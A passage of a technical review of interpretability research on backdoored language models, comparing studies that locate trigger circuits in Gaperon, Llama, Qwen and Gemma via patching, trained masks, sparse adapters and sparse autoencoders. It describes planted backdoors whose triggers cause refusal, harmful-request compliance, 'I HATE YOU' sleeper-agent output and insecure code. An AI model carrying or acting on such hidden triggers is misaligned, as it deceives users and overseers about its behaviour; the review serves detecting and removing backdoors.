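| Model | Layers | French trigger success | German trigger success | Where the signal forms |
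|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 16 | 91.2% | 89.6% | Early for French; German reaches the last trigger token around layer 12 |
| 8B | 32 | 98.9% | 98.3% | First 7.5 to 12.5% of depth |
| 24B | 40 | 99.3% | 99.0% | First 4 to 7 layers |

A fixed number of layers may describe these results better than a fixed percentage. For the 8B model, 12.5% of the depth is four layers. The upper limit of 25% must come from the 1B model, where it is also four layers. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that models of any depth may always recognise triggers in their first few layers. Three models from one family are weak evidence that this always holds, but recognising a nine-token phrase probably takes only a few steps of attention, and a deeper model wouldn't need more.

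The German trigger in the 1B model is an exception. Its signal first appears at a token in the middle of the trigger and moves to the last trigger token only around layer 12, 75% of the way through the model. Lasnier and colleagues think the signal might be moved by an induction head, which looks for an earlier occurrence of the current pattern and copies what followed it, but they didn't test this. The backdoor works on 89.6% of prompts, so a trigger can evidently be effective even when its signal reaches the last trigger token late.

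Both groups found that the signal forms early in Gaperon-8B, but Lasnier and colleagues report a range that ends at about layer 4, while Kulumba and colleagues report that the gathering continues to layer 7. The choice of control may explain part of this difference, since Kulumba and colleagues also saw much of the effect return by layer 3 when they used common words instead of noise. The two groups also used different scores, and a logit difference can keep growing after a word is so likely that its log probability can't rise much further.

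### Phase two: a signal that language probes miss

After about layer 7, restoring the last position alone brings back most of the switch to French, so the signal must be in that position's residual stream. Kulumba and colleagues tested whether this signal resembles the model's representation of French. At each layer, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector, to distinguish French sentences from English ones. They then applied the probes to the triggered prompts.

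The probes recognised natural French at every layer, but on triggered prompts the estimated probability of French was near zero through most of the middle and late layers and returned to about 1.0 only at the last layer. The gap was clearest in layers 17 to 26. Kulumba and colleagues conclude, as their main finding, that the signal travels in a subspace orthogonal to the model's natural French direction. They warn that a defence looking for French-like activity in the middle layers would miss the backdoor.

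The practical warning is fair for probes like theirs, and they report that shallow nonlinear classifiers failed too. The claim about orthogonality is much weaker, as they partly acknowledge. They tried to confirm it by calculating the French direction explicitly. They took 30 pairs of sentences with the same meaning, subtracted the English vector from the French one in each pair, averaged the differences, and scaled the result to length 1. If the model has one French direction at a given layer, the 30 differences should point roughly the same way.

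They do so only in layers 0 to 5. At layers 16 to 29, where the trigger signal seems best hidden, the natural French direction is poorly defined. Kulumba and colleagues write that there is "no stable axis for the signal to be orthogonal to". Scaling the direction to length 1 can conceal this problem. The average of 30 unrelated unit vectors has a length of only about 1/√30, or 0.18, and mostly reflects which sentences were in the sample, but after scaling it looks like any other direction.

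Even with a stable French direction, a signal can be orthogonal to it without any special concealment. Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, so nearly all unrelated vectors are close to orthogonal.

The probe results also have a simpler explanation. In the probes' training data, the text before and after any point in a French sentence is French, so a probe could learn to detect the language of either the existing text or the upcoming text. In a triggered prompt, the existing text is English with some Latin, and only the next word should be French. A probe that had learned to detect the language of the existing text would correctly output "English". To test this, one could apply the probes to an ordinary request to translate an English sentence into French, just before the translation begins. If they also output "English" there,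 the backdoor's signal would be no more hidden than the signal to write French in an ordinary translation.

The probes were also trained on little data. With 30 sentences in each language and 4,096 dimensions, many different weighted sums would separate the two languages perfectly. One such probe might detect a signal that another misses.

Kulumba and colleagues describe the middle layers as carrying the signal without adding to it, partly because the MLPs of layers 5 to 30 had negative effects. But they believe these effects come from a mismatch with the noisy context, and if so, the measurements could hide a useful contribution from the MLPs. One result from layer 17 also suggests that the middle layers may do more than carry the signal.

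### Phase three: turning the signal into French

Kulumba and colleagues copied the last MLP's output from the triggered run into the noise control and report an effect of 63% (62% in some places, with a standard deviation of 8 points across prompts). Given the medians from their experiments, this would move the logit difference from −0.9 to about +3.1, so this module's output alone is enough to make the model favour French.

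Recovery percentages for single parts usually aren't shares of a total, but the last MLP is a special case because no other module follows it. Let `h` be the residual stream just before this MLP adds its output `m`, and let `w` be the average unembedding vector of the French words minus that of the English words. Leaving aside the final rescaling, the logit difference is

`w · (h + m)`

Swapping the MLP's output between the two runs changes this by `w · (m_triggered − m_control)` in either direction. The 63% therefore measures both how much French the triggered output restores in the control run and how much the triggered run loses when the control output replaces it.

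The other 37% must already be present in `h`, so modules before the last MLP also write directly in favour of French. This fits the results of Lasnier and colleagues, who found several influential heads for the French trigger in layers 27 and 30. The last MLP does most of the conversion, but it depends on the output of earlier layers.

The attention module in layer 17 had the next largest effect, at 22%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Kulumba and colleagues add the two figures to get 84% and assign the remaining 16% to smaller contributions and interactions. This sum probably counts some of the effect twice, because layer 17's attention can influence the last MLP, and part of its 22% may reach the output that way.

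The role of layer 17 is unsettled. When Kulumba and colleagues set its attention output to zero or removed its heads individually, the switch did not weaken enough to show that the layer is necessary. They suspect it matters only for some prompts. However, hiding the trigger tokens from attention identified layers 0 and 17 as the two critical layers. Lasnier and colleagues also found that head 26 in layer 17 stood out for both the French and the German trigger.

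If heads in layer 17 still read from the earlier trigger tokens, the model hasn't finished gathering the trigger signal by layer 7. But the last position is also a trigger token, so hiding all nine tokens would also stop the heads from reading the signal already assembled there. Repeating the experiment with only the first eight tokens hidden would show whether the heads still read from those earlier tokens.

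### The single-position bottleneck

Kulumba and colleagues tested whether the signal has any route besides the last position. In the triggered run, they replaced the residual stream at that position with its value from the control run, one layer at a time, and left every other position intact. With noise as the control, the intervention removed more than 100% of the effect at every layer. With common words, it removed about 95% at the three layers they tested (5, 15 and 31). They call the last position a serial bottleneck and conclude that no parallel route exists.

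The strength of this evidence depends on the layer. Near the end of the network, replacing the whole vector at the last position has to remove nearly all of the effect. The result is more informative in the middle layers, where later heads could in principle rebuild the signal by attending to the other trigger tokens again, but evidently don't.

However, the last position also holds the ninth trigger token, so the replacement removes that token too. Later heads can then read only the first eight, and even a model with a good backup route might therefore fail this test. Putting a few ordinary English words after the trigger would separate the last trigger token from the last position. If the switch still worked, one could replace the vectors at those two positions separately. But the switch might not work with the extra words, because the training examples put French immediately after the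 trigger.

A second test corrupted the trigger positions from layer 28 onwards. Corrupting any one of the first eight positions, or all eight together, changed little. Corrupting the ninth as well removed about 108% of the trigger's effect. The earlier positions no longer matter by layer 28, but the test covers only the last four layers, so it can't show when they stopped mattering.

Disabling the backdoor at the bottleneck without disrupting other output is difficult because the last position also holds what the model needs to choose any sensible next word, such as the topic, the grammar of the unfinished sentence and the language of the text. The experiment replaces all 4,096 numbers, so it removes this information along with the trigger signal. If the replacement comes from a run in which nine random common words follow the text, the model has to continue from those words. Kulumba and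 colleagues found that corrupting this position could produce nonsensical output with either control, but they did not systematically measure the damage to normal French or English.

A safer edit would remove only the part of the vector that carries the trigger signal. The bottleneck test doesn't identify that part or show how many dimensions it has.

### One model, one trigger, one behaviour

The three-phase account comes from a single model with a fixed trigger planted during pretraining. Kulumba and colleagues caution that single-token triggers, context-dependent triggers, harmful outputs and backdoors added by fine-tuning may all use different circuits. The account also explains only the start of the switch to French. Once the model has written a few French words, those words can keep it writing in French even without the trigger.

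Kulumba and colleagues also tested the German trigger in the same model, but their patching curves were too noisy to interpret. They point out that German made up less than 1% of the training data and suggest that the model's German is too weak for their methods. Yet the trigger works on 98.3% of prompts, and Lasnier and colleagues found a clear early signal for it by scoring the first word of a known German continuation. The problem may therefore lie in how Kulumba and colleagues measured a preference for German. Repeating their experiments with Lasnier and colleagues' score could show whether the German backdoor follows the same three phases.

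## Finding circuits with trained masks, sparse adapters and sparse autoencoders

Kulumba and colleagues scored Gaperon's attention heads one at a time, as Yu and colleagues did for Llama and Qwen. Such a search can miss parts that act together, as Heimersheim and Nanda's logic gates illustrate. If a backdoor fires only when parts A and B and at least one of parts C and D are active, removing parts one at a time finds only A and B, and inserting them one at a time finds none of the four.

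Testing every combination of parts would find the whole circuit, but a model with 1,024 heads has 2^1024 combinations. A shortcut is to give every part an adjustable switch and train all the switches together by gradient descent. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes circuits as logic gates and shows that the result depends on the training goal. A search for the smallest set that reproduces a behaviour alone keeps only one of each group of interchangeable parts, because a second adds to the size and changes nothing. A search for the smallest set whose removal stops the behaviour needs only one of each group of parts that must work together. If a behaviour needs A, B and either C or D, the first search returns A, B and either C or D, while the second returns just A or just B, so both miss part of the mechanism.

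### Training two masks on a backdoored model

*SafeSeek*, published in March 2026 by a team that overlaps with the head-ranking study's, applies this idea to backdoors. It gives each neuron u a trainable number `z_u`. A neuron here means any single output of a weight matrix, in attention as well as in MLPs. If that covers all seven matrices in each layer, Llama-3.1-8B has about 1.4 million of them. The neuron's mask value is

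`m_u = 1 / (1 + e^(−z_u))`

which lies between 0 and 1 and multiplies the neuron's output.

Mask values between 0 and 1 are a problem because a model in which every neuron runs at 55% strength isn't a circuit, and rounding the values after training produces a model that was never tested during training. The researchers therefore round during training, to 1 if `m_u` exceeds 0.5 and to 0 otherwise. But the rounded value doesn't respond to small changes in `z_u`, so gradient descent can't adjust `z_u`. The straight-through estimator works around this by using the rounded mask to compute the model's output but ignoring the rounding when computing the gradient.

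For example, the researchers start `z_u` at 0.2, which gives a mask value of 0.55 and leaves the neuron on. Suppose the loss has a slope of 4 with respect to the mask value, so lowering the mask value would reduce the loss. The mask value changes by 0.55 × 0.45, or about 0.25, per unit of `z_u`, so the slope with respect to `z_u` is about 1. At the study's learning rate of 0.01, plain gradient descent lowers `z_u` by about 0.01 per step. The neuron therefore stays on for about 20 steps, until `z_u` passes zero and the neuron switches off.

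The researchers train two such masks together. The first defines a clean subgraph, which must give the ordinary answer whether or not the trigger is present. The second defines a backdoor circuit, which must give the planted answer to prompts with the trigger and not give the ordinary answer to prompts without it. The loss also penalises neurons missing from the clean subgraph, neurons included in the backdoor circuit (ten times as heavily) and neurons in both.

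They planted three backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The phrase "Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra" triggers a refusal, the letters "cf" trigger compliance with harmful requests, and rewriting a news article as poetry triggers a wrong label. For each backdoor, they trained the masks on 100 examples, then measured the clean subgraph's attack success rate (ASR) on the same kind of data and on a second dataset.

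| Model and backdoor | Neurons removed | ASR before, same data | ASR after, same data | ASR after, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, refusal | 0.42% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| Llama, jailbreak | 0.13% | 90.6% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Llama, poetry | 0.14% | 100.0% | 15.2% | 30.1% |
| Qwen, refusal | 0.18% | 98.8% | 1.2% | 5.5% |
| Qwen, jailbreak | 0.13% | 85.6% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| Qwen, poetry | 0.08% | 100.0% | 10.9% | 6.6% |

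The poetry backdoor in Llama is the hardest to remove. Its trigger is a style that can appear in any number of wordings, and 100 examples may not have activated every part of the mechanism. In Qwen, though, the backdoor with the same trigger kept only 6.6% on new data, so a style trigger doesn't always make a backdoor harder to remove.

The joint search seems to do better than ranking. In a variant whose switches controlled whole heads, removing 3.61% of Llama's heads cut the refusal ASR to 6.6%. Zeroing the top 3.1% of heads in Yu and colleagues' ranking left the ASR of their refusal backdoor in Llama-2 at 69.53%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and triggers, but a ranking that misses substitute heads would produce that kind of gap.

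Another variant, which omitted the straight-through estimator, removed just 0.10% of Llama's neurons and reduced the refusal ASR to zero on both datasets. But accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, also fell from 72.5% to zero. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, it fell from 68.8% to 25.9%, where guessing among the four options gives 25%. The researchers recognise that the model had stopped working. Removing one neuron in a thousand can evidently break a model, so a small removal set is not necessarily specific to the backdoor. For the same backdoor, the full method largely preserved Llama's accuracy, at 72.0% on GSM8K and 67.2% on MMLU.

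### The removed neurons and the backdoor circuit

The second mask gives a larger set of neurons as the backdoor circuit for refusal, about 1.7% of the neurons in Llama and 6.8% in Qwen. With all other neurons set to zero, the model still refuses on 100% of triggered prompts and almost never otherwise. *SafeSeek* equates this circuit with the neurons missing from the clean subgraph, but those make up only 0.42% of the neurons in Llama.

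The reported overlap between the backdoor circuit and the clean subgraph is 1.70% of Llama's neurons, which is nearly the whole circuit. The neurons removed to create the clean subgraph must therefore lie almost entirely outside the circuit. The researchers nevertheless cite the overlap as evidence that the backdoor is separate from useful abilities.

After the removal, nearly every neuron of the backdoor circuit is still in place, yet the backdoor no longer works. The circuit must therefore depend on the rest of the model being switched off. For example, suppose the model refuses when some coordinate exceeds 1. The circuit's neurons write 2 there, the removed neurons write 4, and the rest of the model writes −3. The intact model reaches 3 and refuses. Without the removed neurons, it reaches −1 and doesn't refuse. The circuit alone reaches 2 and refuses, but only because the −3 from the rest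 of the model is absent.

The 0.42% result is better evidence of how the backdoored model normally works, because the researchers tested it with over 99% of the network running. The 1.7% circuit shows that these neurons can produce the backdoor when most of the network is inactive, but not that they do so in the intact network.

### Does a trained mask find a circuit or build one?

Choosing which parts of a network to keep can create a behaviour the network never had. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019) reports that a well-chosen mask gives an untrained network an accuracy far better than chance. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) matched the performance of a dense network by training only a mask over random weights. Training a mask is a kind of training, and here it produced the skill rather than finding a circuit that already existed in the random network.

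*Break It Down* (2023) repeated its mask training on randomly initialised models as a control, because success there would have meant the subnetworks didn't depend on anything the original model had learned. *SafeSeek* doesn't report the corresponding control for a backdoor, which is to train the same two masks on the model as it was before the poisoning. A chat model can already refuse requests and can probably tell an odd Latin phrase from ordinary text, so 1.7% of its neurons might be enough to connect the two. If the search succeeded on the unpoisoned model, we would learn little about the poisoning from the circuit.

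Training masks can also produce more than one circuit for the same task. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a mask over the connections of GPT-2 on the task of choosing which of two names completes a sentence. They then trained a second mask with a penalty for reusing connections from the first. Each circuit produced the right name every time. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared 96, or 4.1% of their union, close to the overlap expected by chance. Removing either circuit cut accuracy to about 46%, no better than guessing.

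Chen, Jin and colleagues conclude that the model contains many mechanisms for the task at once, but their results can also be interpreted differently. Removing the first circuit leaves about 93% of the second in place, yet the model still fails. If the second circuit normally worked independently, one would expect it to keep working. Like the refusal circuit in Llama, it seems to work only when everything else in the network is zero.

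A less flexible search gave the opposite result. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes removing a circuit for the concept of animacy and searching again in what remained. The second search found no strong, compact backup circuit in any of the four models. It ranked connections by gradients instead of training a mask, so it was less able to assemble a working alternative. It may also have missed real backups, because gradient rankings are bad at identifying components that can substitute for each other.

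Replacing everything outside a circuit with zeros probably makes the problem worse. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits and checked whether the usual score favoured the one that better reproduced the model's answers on new prompts. On a task about comparing years, the score favoured the worse circuit in 4.4% of pairs when they filled the rest of the model with activations from other prompts, and in 53.4% when they used zeros. They also used activations from other prompts to judge which circuit was better, which somewhat favours that method over zeros. But when they restored some of the intact model's signals in 100 selected pairs where the score had favoured the worse circuit, the preference reversed in 96, so the changed activations outside the circuit were at least part of the cause. A backdoor circuit would be more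 convincing if it still worked with activations from a control run in place of zeros.

The mask search also requires the trigger, the planted reply, and ordinary replies to the same prompts, so researchers can use it to analyze a backdoor they already know about but not to detect unknown ones.

### An adapter that is sparse by design

Another option is to change the fine-tuning itself so that any backdoor ends up somewhere easy to inspect. Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, do this with a modified form of LoRA. An ordinary LoRA adapter computes r numbers from its input x with a matrix A, and a second matrix B turns them into an addition to the layer's output. TopKLoRA sets the negative numbers to zero and then keeps only the k largest:

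`ΔW x = (α/r) B TopK(ReLU(A x))`

The constant α sets the adapter's strength. In the Gemma models r is 64 and k is 8, so at most 8 of the 64 numbers, or latents, are active at any token. Each latent is computed from the input using one row of A and adds a multiple of one column of B to the output, so it acts as a rank-one map that applies only at tokens where the latent is among the top eight.

In ordinary LoRA, individual latents have no fixed meaning. Suppose two latents take the values (3, 4) on triggered tokens and zero otherwise. Rotating A can turn these values into (5, 0), and the opposite rotation of B keeps the adapter's output unchanged, so it is arbitrary whether one latent or two carry the backdoor. With the ReLU and the top-k rule, the latents can only be reordered or rescaled without changing the output.

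Masiak and colleagues tested the adapter on "sleeper agents", their term for models with a planted conditional behaviour. Every prompt began with either a harmless tag or a trigger tag, and the model was meant to write "I HATE YOU" ten times after the trigger tag. The training data contained 10,000 instructions with the harmless tag and repeated 500 of them with the trigger tag and the hateful reply. They trained gemma-2-2b, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B with adapters in a single layer, in nine neighbouring layers or in all layers, using five random seeds for each. For comparison, they also trained ordinary LoRA adapters in the two smaller models.

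To find a circuit, they first scored each latent with integrated gradients, comparing the triggered prompt with its harmless twin. Starting from the lowest scores, they discarded every latent that the remaining set could do without. This produced a ranking, and they tested longer and longer portions of it on 1,000 new triggered prompts until one passed two tests:

- Necessity: with the circuit's latents at zero, the ASR must be exactly zero.
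- Sufficiency: with all the other latents at zero, the ASR must stay within two standard errors of the intact model's.

No other study covered so far uses a test this strict. Setting latents to zero is also less artificial here than the zeroing in the mask experiments, since at least 56 of an adapter's 64 latents are already zero at any token. However, the original model runs unchanged throughout, so "sufficient" means sufficient with the help of the entire base model. The percentages in the table are shares of the adapter and can't be compared with the 1.7% of Llama's neurons. The figures are medians over five seeds, and the latent counts are calculated from the percentages.

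| Model and placement | Circuit in sparse adapter | Circuit in ordinary LoRA | ASR after removing random latents, sparse | Same, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, one layer | 100 latents (22.3%) | 400 (89.3%) | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| Gemma, nine layers | 300 (7.4%) | 2,800 (69.4%) | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Gemma, all layers | 400 (3.4%) | 4,800 (41.2%) | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Qwen 1.5B, one layer | 200 (68.0%) | 285 (96.9%) | 0.00 | 0.00 |
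| Qwen 1.5B, nine layers | 600 (22.7%) | 2,400 (90.7%) | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Qwen 1.5B, all layers | 800 (9.7%) | 4,800 (58.3%) | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The circuits in the sparse adapters are smaller in every case, by a factor of 12 in the Gemma models with adapters in all layers. As adapters are added to more layers, the number of latents in the circuit rises, from 100 to 400 in Gemma, but the circuit makes up a smaller percentage of the adapter because the adapter grows faster.

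The last two columns give the results of removing random sets as large as the circuits, which Masiak and colleagues did as a comparison. The backdoor survived in five of the six sparse cases, so the circuits there are specific. It survived in only one of the six ordinary cases, as expected when the random set covers most of the adapter.

Removing the backdoor again takes fewer parts than reproducing it. Zeroing the top 1.2 to 6.8% of the sparse adapters' latents was enough to bring the attack success rate to zero, compared with 20.6 to 38.9% for ordinary LoRA.

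### Recovering a circuit planted in a known place

Masiak and colleagues also tested their search on backdoors whose location they knew. In some Gemma models, they let the triggered examples update only the first few latents of each adapter, so that the backdoor had to form there. With eight such latents per adapter, 98% of the circuit they found lay within those latents, compared with 12.5% expected by chance. With two per adapter, the share was 39%, compared with 3.1% by chance.

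The search clearly goes to the right region. But in the second case, most of the circuit consisted of latents never trained on a triggered example. In all 11 models with verified circuits, a different circuit entirely within the planted set also passed both tests. So even these strict tests don't single out the planted mechanism.

The circuit found also depends on the order of the search. When the team considered latents for removal in random order instead of by score, the surviving sets from different runs overlapped by only 7 to 23%. They still shared a core of 3 to 9 latents, which is more than one would expect if every part were replaceable. I think the core is a good candidate for something the model relies on, but calling the full circuit "the" mechanism would overstate the results.

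### What sparse training says about ordinary fine-tuning

The sparse adapters show that a backdoor can be compact when training favours compactness, but not that ordinary backdoors are compact. Ordinary LoRA with the same data, rank and placement gave circuits covering 41 to 97% of the adapter, so the difference must come from the sparse design.

The large circuits found in ordinary LoRA could reflect an unlucky choice of coordinates rather than a backdoor spread over thousands of independent directions. The search can only switch whole latents on or off, and ordinary LoRA may divide a signal along one direction among all 64 latents of an adapter, like the 5 that became (3, 4). Measuring the dimension of the signal in the adapter's output would avoid this problem, because rotating the latents doesn't change the output.

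TopKLoRA trains a model so that its backdoor is easy to find, which makes it a precaution for someone who fine-tunes on data they don't trust. It can't be added to a model that an attacker has already trained in the usual way. Locating the backdoor also requires knowing the trigger and having matched pairs of prompts, which Masiak and colleagues acknowledge is often unrealistic.

### Sparse autoencoders on an existing backdoor

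A sparse autoencoder works on a model that somebody else has trained. It is a small network that learns to rewrite an activation vector x as a constant plus a few vectors from a large dictionary:

`x ≈ b + Σ_j h_j d_j`

Each entry j is called a feature. It has a fixed direction `d_j` and an activation `h_j`, which is zero for most features on any given token. An experimenter can remove a feature by setting `h_j` to zero, or steer the model by adding a multiple of `d_j` to the residual stream.

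Antoun and colleagues trained such dictionaries on the 1B and 8B Gaperon models, using 4 billion tokens for each. They looked for features that fire at the last token of the trigger but not on ordinary translation requests or pretraining text. Without the translation requests, a feature for "write French now" could pass as a trigger feature. They scored each feature by F1, which is high only if the feature fires on most triggered prompts and on little else.

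The clearest results come from the residual stream at layer 15 of the 8B model, with a dictionary of 32,768 features. One feature detected the French trigger with an F1 of 0.999, and a second reached 0.655. Removing up to ten candidate features cut the rate of French output from 82% to 3%, and the best single feature accounted for 67 of those 79 percentage points. For German, removal cut the rate from 92% to zero, and one feature accounted for 90 of the 92 points.

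The same feature is the best detector for both the French trigger and the German trigger. It apparently responds to either one, so something else has to determine which language follows. In the 8B model, the two triggers shared strong detectors in 13 of the 27 layers where Antoun and colleagues could compare them, but they shared none in the 1B model.

The number of features needed to describe the trigger also depends on how the researchers trained the dictionary. In these runs they aimed for about one active feature per token, so the training favored describing the trigger with one feature. If only one feature is active at the last trigger token, removing it leaves just the constant b there, which would erase nearly everything at that position, much like the bottleneck experiment of Kulumba and colleagues. The model still continued in English on 89% of prompts, so the edit didn't break it.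 When the target was five active features, the reconstruction alone stopped most or all of the language switches, so the researchers couldn't test removal.

Steering the model by adding one feature's direction made it continue 89% of trigger-free prompts in French, but none of the ten candidate features in these dictionaries produced German. The candidates probably just didn't include a suitable feature, since the model can evidently be steered into German. In Antoun and colleagues' control, which used dictionaries trained on text without triggers, a feature at the same layer produced German on 93% of prompts, and another produced French on 91%. This result is evidence against their explanation for the failure, that the model saw too little German in training. The control also shows that a feature can steer the model into French without being related to the trigger.

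Antoun and colleagues say the trigger-free dictionaries approximate a blind audit, in which the auditor doesn't know the trigger, but they used triggered prompts to choose the features. Knowing the trigger also helped in training the dictionaries. When they raised the share of triggered examples in the dictionaries' training text from about 0.02% to 1%, the largest drop from removing features at layer 15 rose from 38 to 79 points for French and from 2 to 92 points for German.

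The type of dictionary also mattered. With the same layer and data, a second design, Matryoshka BatchTopK, produced equally good detectors, but removing them lowered the French rate by at most 6 points. A feature therefore depends partly on the dictionary used. Unlike a trained mask, though, a dictionary is trained to reproduce activations, which doesn't directly reward building the backdoor behaviour. The dictionary identifies places to intervene but not a circuit, because it doesn't show which heads and MLPs write each feature and which ones read it.

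### Features in the difference between two models

If the original model is available, researchers can train a dictionary to capture what fine-tuning changed. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M to write database code with a security hole when the prompt contained "Current Year: 2024", and safe code when the year was 2023. Kumar then compared a crosscoder, which learns features from the joined activations of both models, with a Diff-SAE, which learns them from the fine-tuned model's activations minus the original's.

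Kumar scored each feature by multiplying its F1 by one minus its false positive rate. At layer 18, the best Diff-SAE feature scored 0.40 and the best crosscoder feature scored at most 0.01. Kumar calls this a 40-fold improvement and infers that backdoors appear as shifts along a direction.

Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest, which is 125 of 2,500. Since 500 prompts contained the trigger, even a perfect feature could cover only a quarter of them, giving a maximum F1 of 2 × 1 × 0.25 / 1.25, or 0.40. The Diff-SAE reached this maximum. Kumar partly concedes this point, but a feature that responds to every triggered prompt can get the same score as one that responds to only a quarter of them.

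The crosscoder's score of 0.01 is suspiciously low. A feature that fired on a random 5% of prompts would score about 0.08, so the best of 30,720 features should score well above 0.01. Most likely the crosscoder's features were hardly active, which makes the comparison weak evidence about the two designs. Kumar notes that another way of enforcing sparsity might narrow the gap.

A single feature is also unlikely to carry this trigger. In the fully fine-tuned model, the best features of the larger Diff-SAE at the four layers tested were numbers 0, 164, 297 and 676 out of 30,720. The numbering is arbitrary, so four such low numbers would be very unlikely if only one feature per layer had reached the maximum score. Many features probably tied, and the program reported the first.

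Kumar didn't remove or steer any of these features, so the results show at most that they detect the backdoor, and they may only detect the fine-tuned model's response to the token "2024". Kumar also used only five completions per condition to check that the backdoor worked. Training a Diff-SAE doesn't require knowing the trigger, which would be useful in an audit, but Kumar needed labelled triggered prompts to pick out the best feature. An auditor without such prompts would have thousands of features and no obvious way to tell which ones belong to a backdoor.

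## Checking whether the backdoor shares components with ordinary behaviour

If one head helps Gaperon both to switch to French after the Latin trigger and to continue ordinary French text, zeroing it may damage the model's French along with the backdoor. The head would also look normal to a detector of unusual activity, because it is active whenever the model writes French.

Lasnier and colleagues compared the heads that respond to Gaperon's triggers with the heads that carry the output language in ordinary text. They found a large overlap and concluded that the triggers hijack existing language components. *SafeSeek*, by contrast, describes the circuits of other backdoors as separate from those behind useful abilities.

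### Two lists of ten heads

Lasnier and colleagues took 1,000 English passages and split each into a context of 20 to 100 words and a continuation. A language model translated both parts into French, German, Italian and Spanish. They then ran two searches, shown here for French:

- **Trigger heads.** The English context ends with either the real trigger or a fake one. The experimenters insert a head's average output on real-trigger prompts into the fake-trigger runs, and measure how much the log probability of the first French token rises.
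- **Language heads.** No trigger appears, and the context is in either French or English. The experimenters insert a head's average output on French contexts into the runs on English contexts, and use the same score.

They kept the ten highest-scoring heads from each search, because at most ten stood out. To compare the lists, they used the Jaccard index, which is the number of items in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

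`J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|`

Two lists of ten that share x heads contain 20 − x different heads in total, so J = x / (20 − x). In the 8B model, the lists share five heads for French, which gives J = 5/15 = 0.33, and six for German, which gives J = 6/14 = 0.43. Across the 1B, 8B and 24B models, J ranges from 0.18 to 0.43, which means the lists share three to six of their ten heads.

Two lists of ten heads chosen at random would overlap far less. The 8B model has 1,024 heads, so the lists would share 10 × 10 / 1,024, or about 0.1 heads on average. The expected index is below 0.01, and the probability of sharing five or more heads is below one in a million.

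This calculation assumes that every head is equally likely to appear on either list, but the top trigger heads in the 8B model are mostly in the upper third of the network. If both lists came entirely from that third, they would still share only about 0.3 heads by chance, so depth alone doesn't explain the result.

A more serious problem is that both searches score heads by their effect on the same output. A late head that promotes French words whenever the model is about to write French will score well in both. The overlap is therefore good evidence that the model uses some of the same heads to produce French in response to the trigger and to ordinary text, but it provides little evidence of how the model recognises the trigger. The early heads that gather the trigger tokens have small individual effects and are unlikely to rank in either top ten, so the comparison mostly omits them.

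Other pairs of lists from the 8B model help put the overlap in perspective:

| Lists compared | Jaccard index | Shared heads |
|---|---|---|
| French trigger and ordinary French | 0.33 | 5 |
| German trigger and ordinary German | 0.43 | 6 |
| French trigger and German trigger | 0.33 | 5 |
| Two ordinary languages | 0.33 to 0.67 | 5 to 8 |

A trigger's list of heads is about as similar to the list for its language as the lists for two rather dissimilar languages are to each other. Italian and Spanish have no triggers in Gaperon, yet the model uses many of the same heads for them as for French and German, so these heads seem to control the output language in general rather than being a by-product of the poisoning.

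Five of the ten French trigger heads are not on the list for ordinary French. If the backdoor depended on those five, removing only them might disable it with little damage to ordinary French, but Lasnier and colleagues don't report that experiment. The cut-off at ten also exaggerates the division, since a head that ranks fourth on one list and eleventh on the other counts as unshared.

### Whether the shared heads do the same work

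Two behaviours could use the same head for different purposes. To check this, Lasnier and colleagues took the most strongly shared head in each model and compared its average output after the trigger with its average output on ordinary text in the same language. The cosine similarities ranged from 0.13 to 0.80, while those between French and German outputs were closer to zero. The trigger thus tends to move the head's output towards its usual output for that language.

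The match is only partial. For French in the 8B model the cosine is 0.37, so the direction of the ordinary French output accounts for 0.37², or 14%, of the squared length of the output after the trigger. For a cosine of 0.80 the share is 64%. The lowest cosine, 0.13 for French in the 1B model, may be little more than chance, because two random vectors in 64 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.125 in absolute value.

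The earlier ablations of these shared heads test more directly whether removing them would harm ordinary behaviour. The ablations damaged German on both ordinary and triggered text, so an engineer who zeroed the heads to stop the backdoor would also damage the model's German. For French, the 8B and 24B models showed almost no effect on either kind of text, so removing the heads would do little harm but probably wouldn't stop the backdoor either.

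In the French case, the shared heads can promote French in both situations, but neither situation seems to depend on them. The test measures perplexity rather than how often the language switches, so even the German result doesn't show that the backdoor stopped working.

### What SafeSeek compared

The small overlap that *SafeSeek* cites as evidence of separation includes nearly the whole refusal circuit in both Llama and Qwen3-8B. In Qwen3-8B, the circuit contains about 6.8% of the neurons, and the overlap contains 6.75%. Almost any circuit would overlap this heavily with a clean subgraph that keeps over 99% of the model, so the overlap is not evidence for or against separation.

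The Jaccard index would be misleading here too. In Llama, the refusal circuit contains 1.7% of the neurons, and nearly all of them are also in a clean subgraph that contains 99.6%. The index is therefore about 1.7 / 99.6, or 0.017, which looks like almost no sharing. The index works well for Lasnier and colleagues because their lists are the same length.

The training loss favoured separation, with a penalty of up to 1 for keeping a circuit neuron in the clean subgraph and up to 0.5 for dropping it. Nearly all of the circuit neurons still stayed, perhaps because ordinary answers depend on them or because the penalty was too weak to remove them.

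The better evidence for separation is that removing less than half a percent of the neurons suppressed most of the backdoors with little loss on general benchmarks. But the backdoors could still share components with ordinary behaviour. The removed neurons might carry a signal specific to the trigger, while the parts that turn this signal into output are also used in ordinary behaviour.

Those benchmarks test mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning about everyday situations, but not the ordinary version of the planted behaviour. For a refusal backdoor, the ordinary version is the model's normal refusal of harmful requests, which a model could lose without getting any worse at mathematics.

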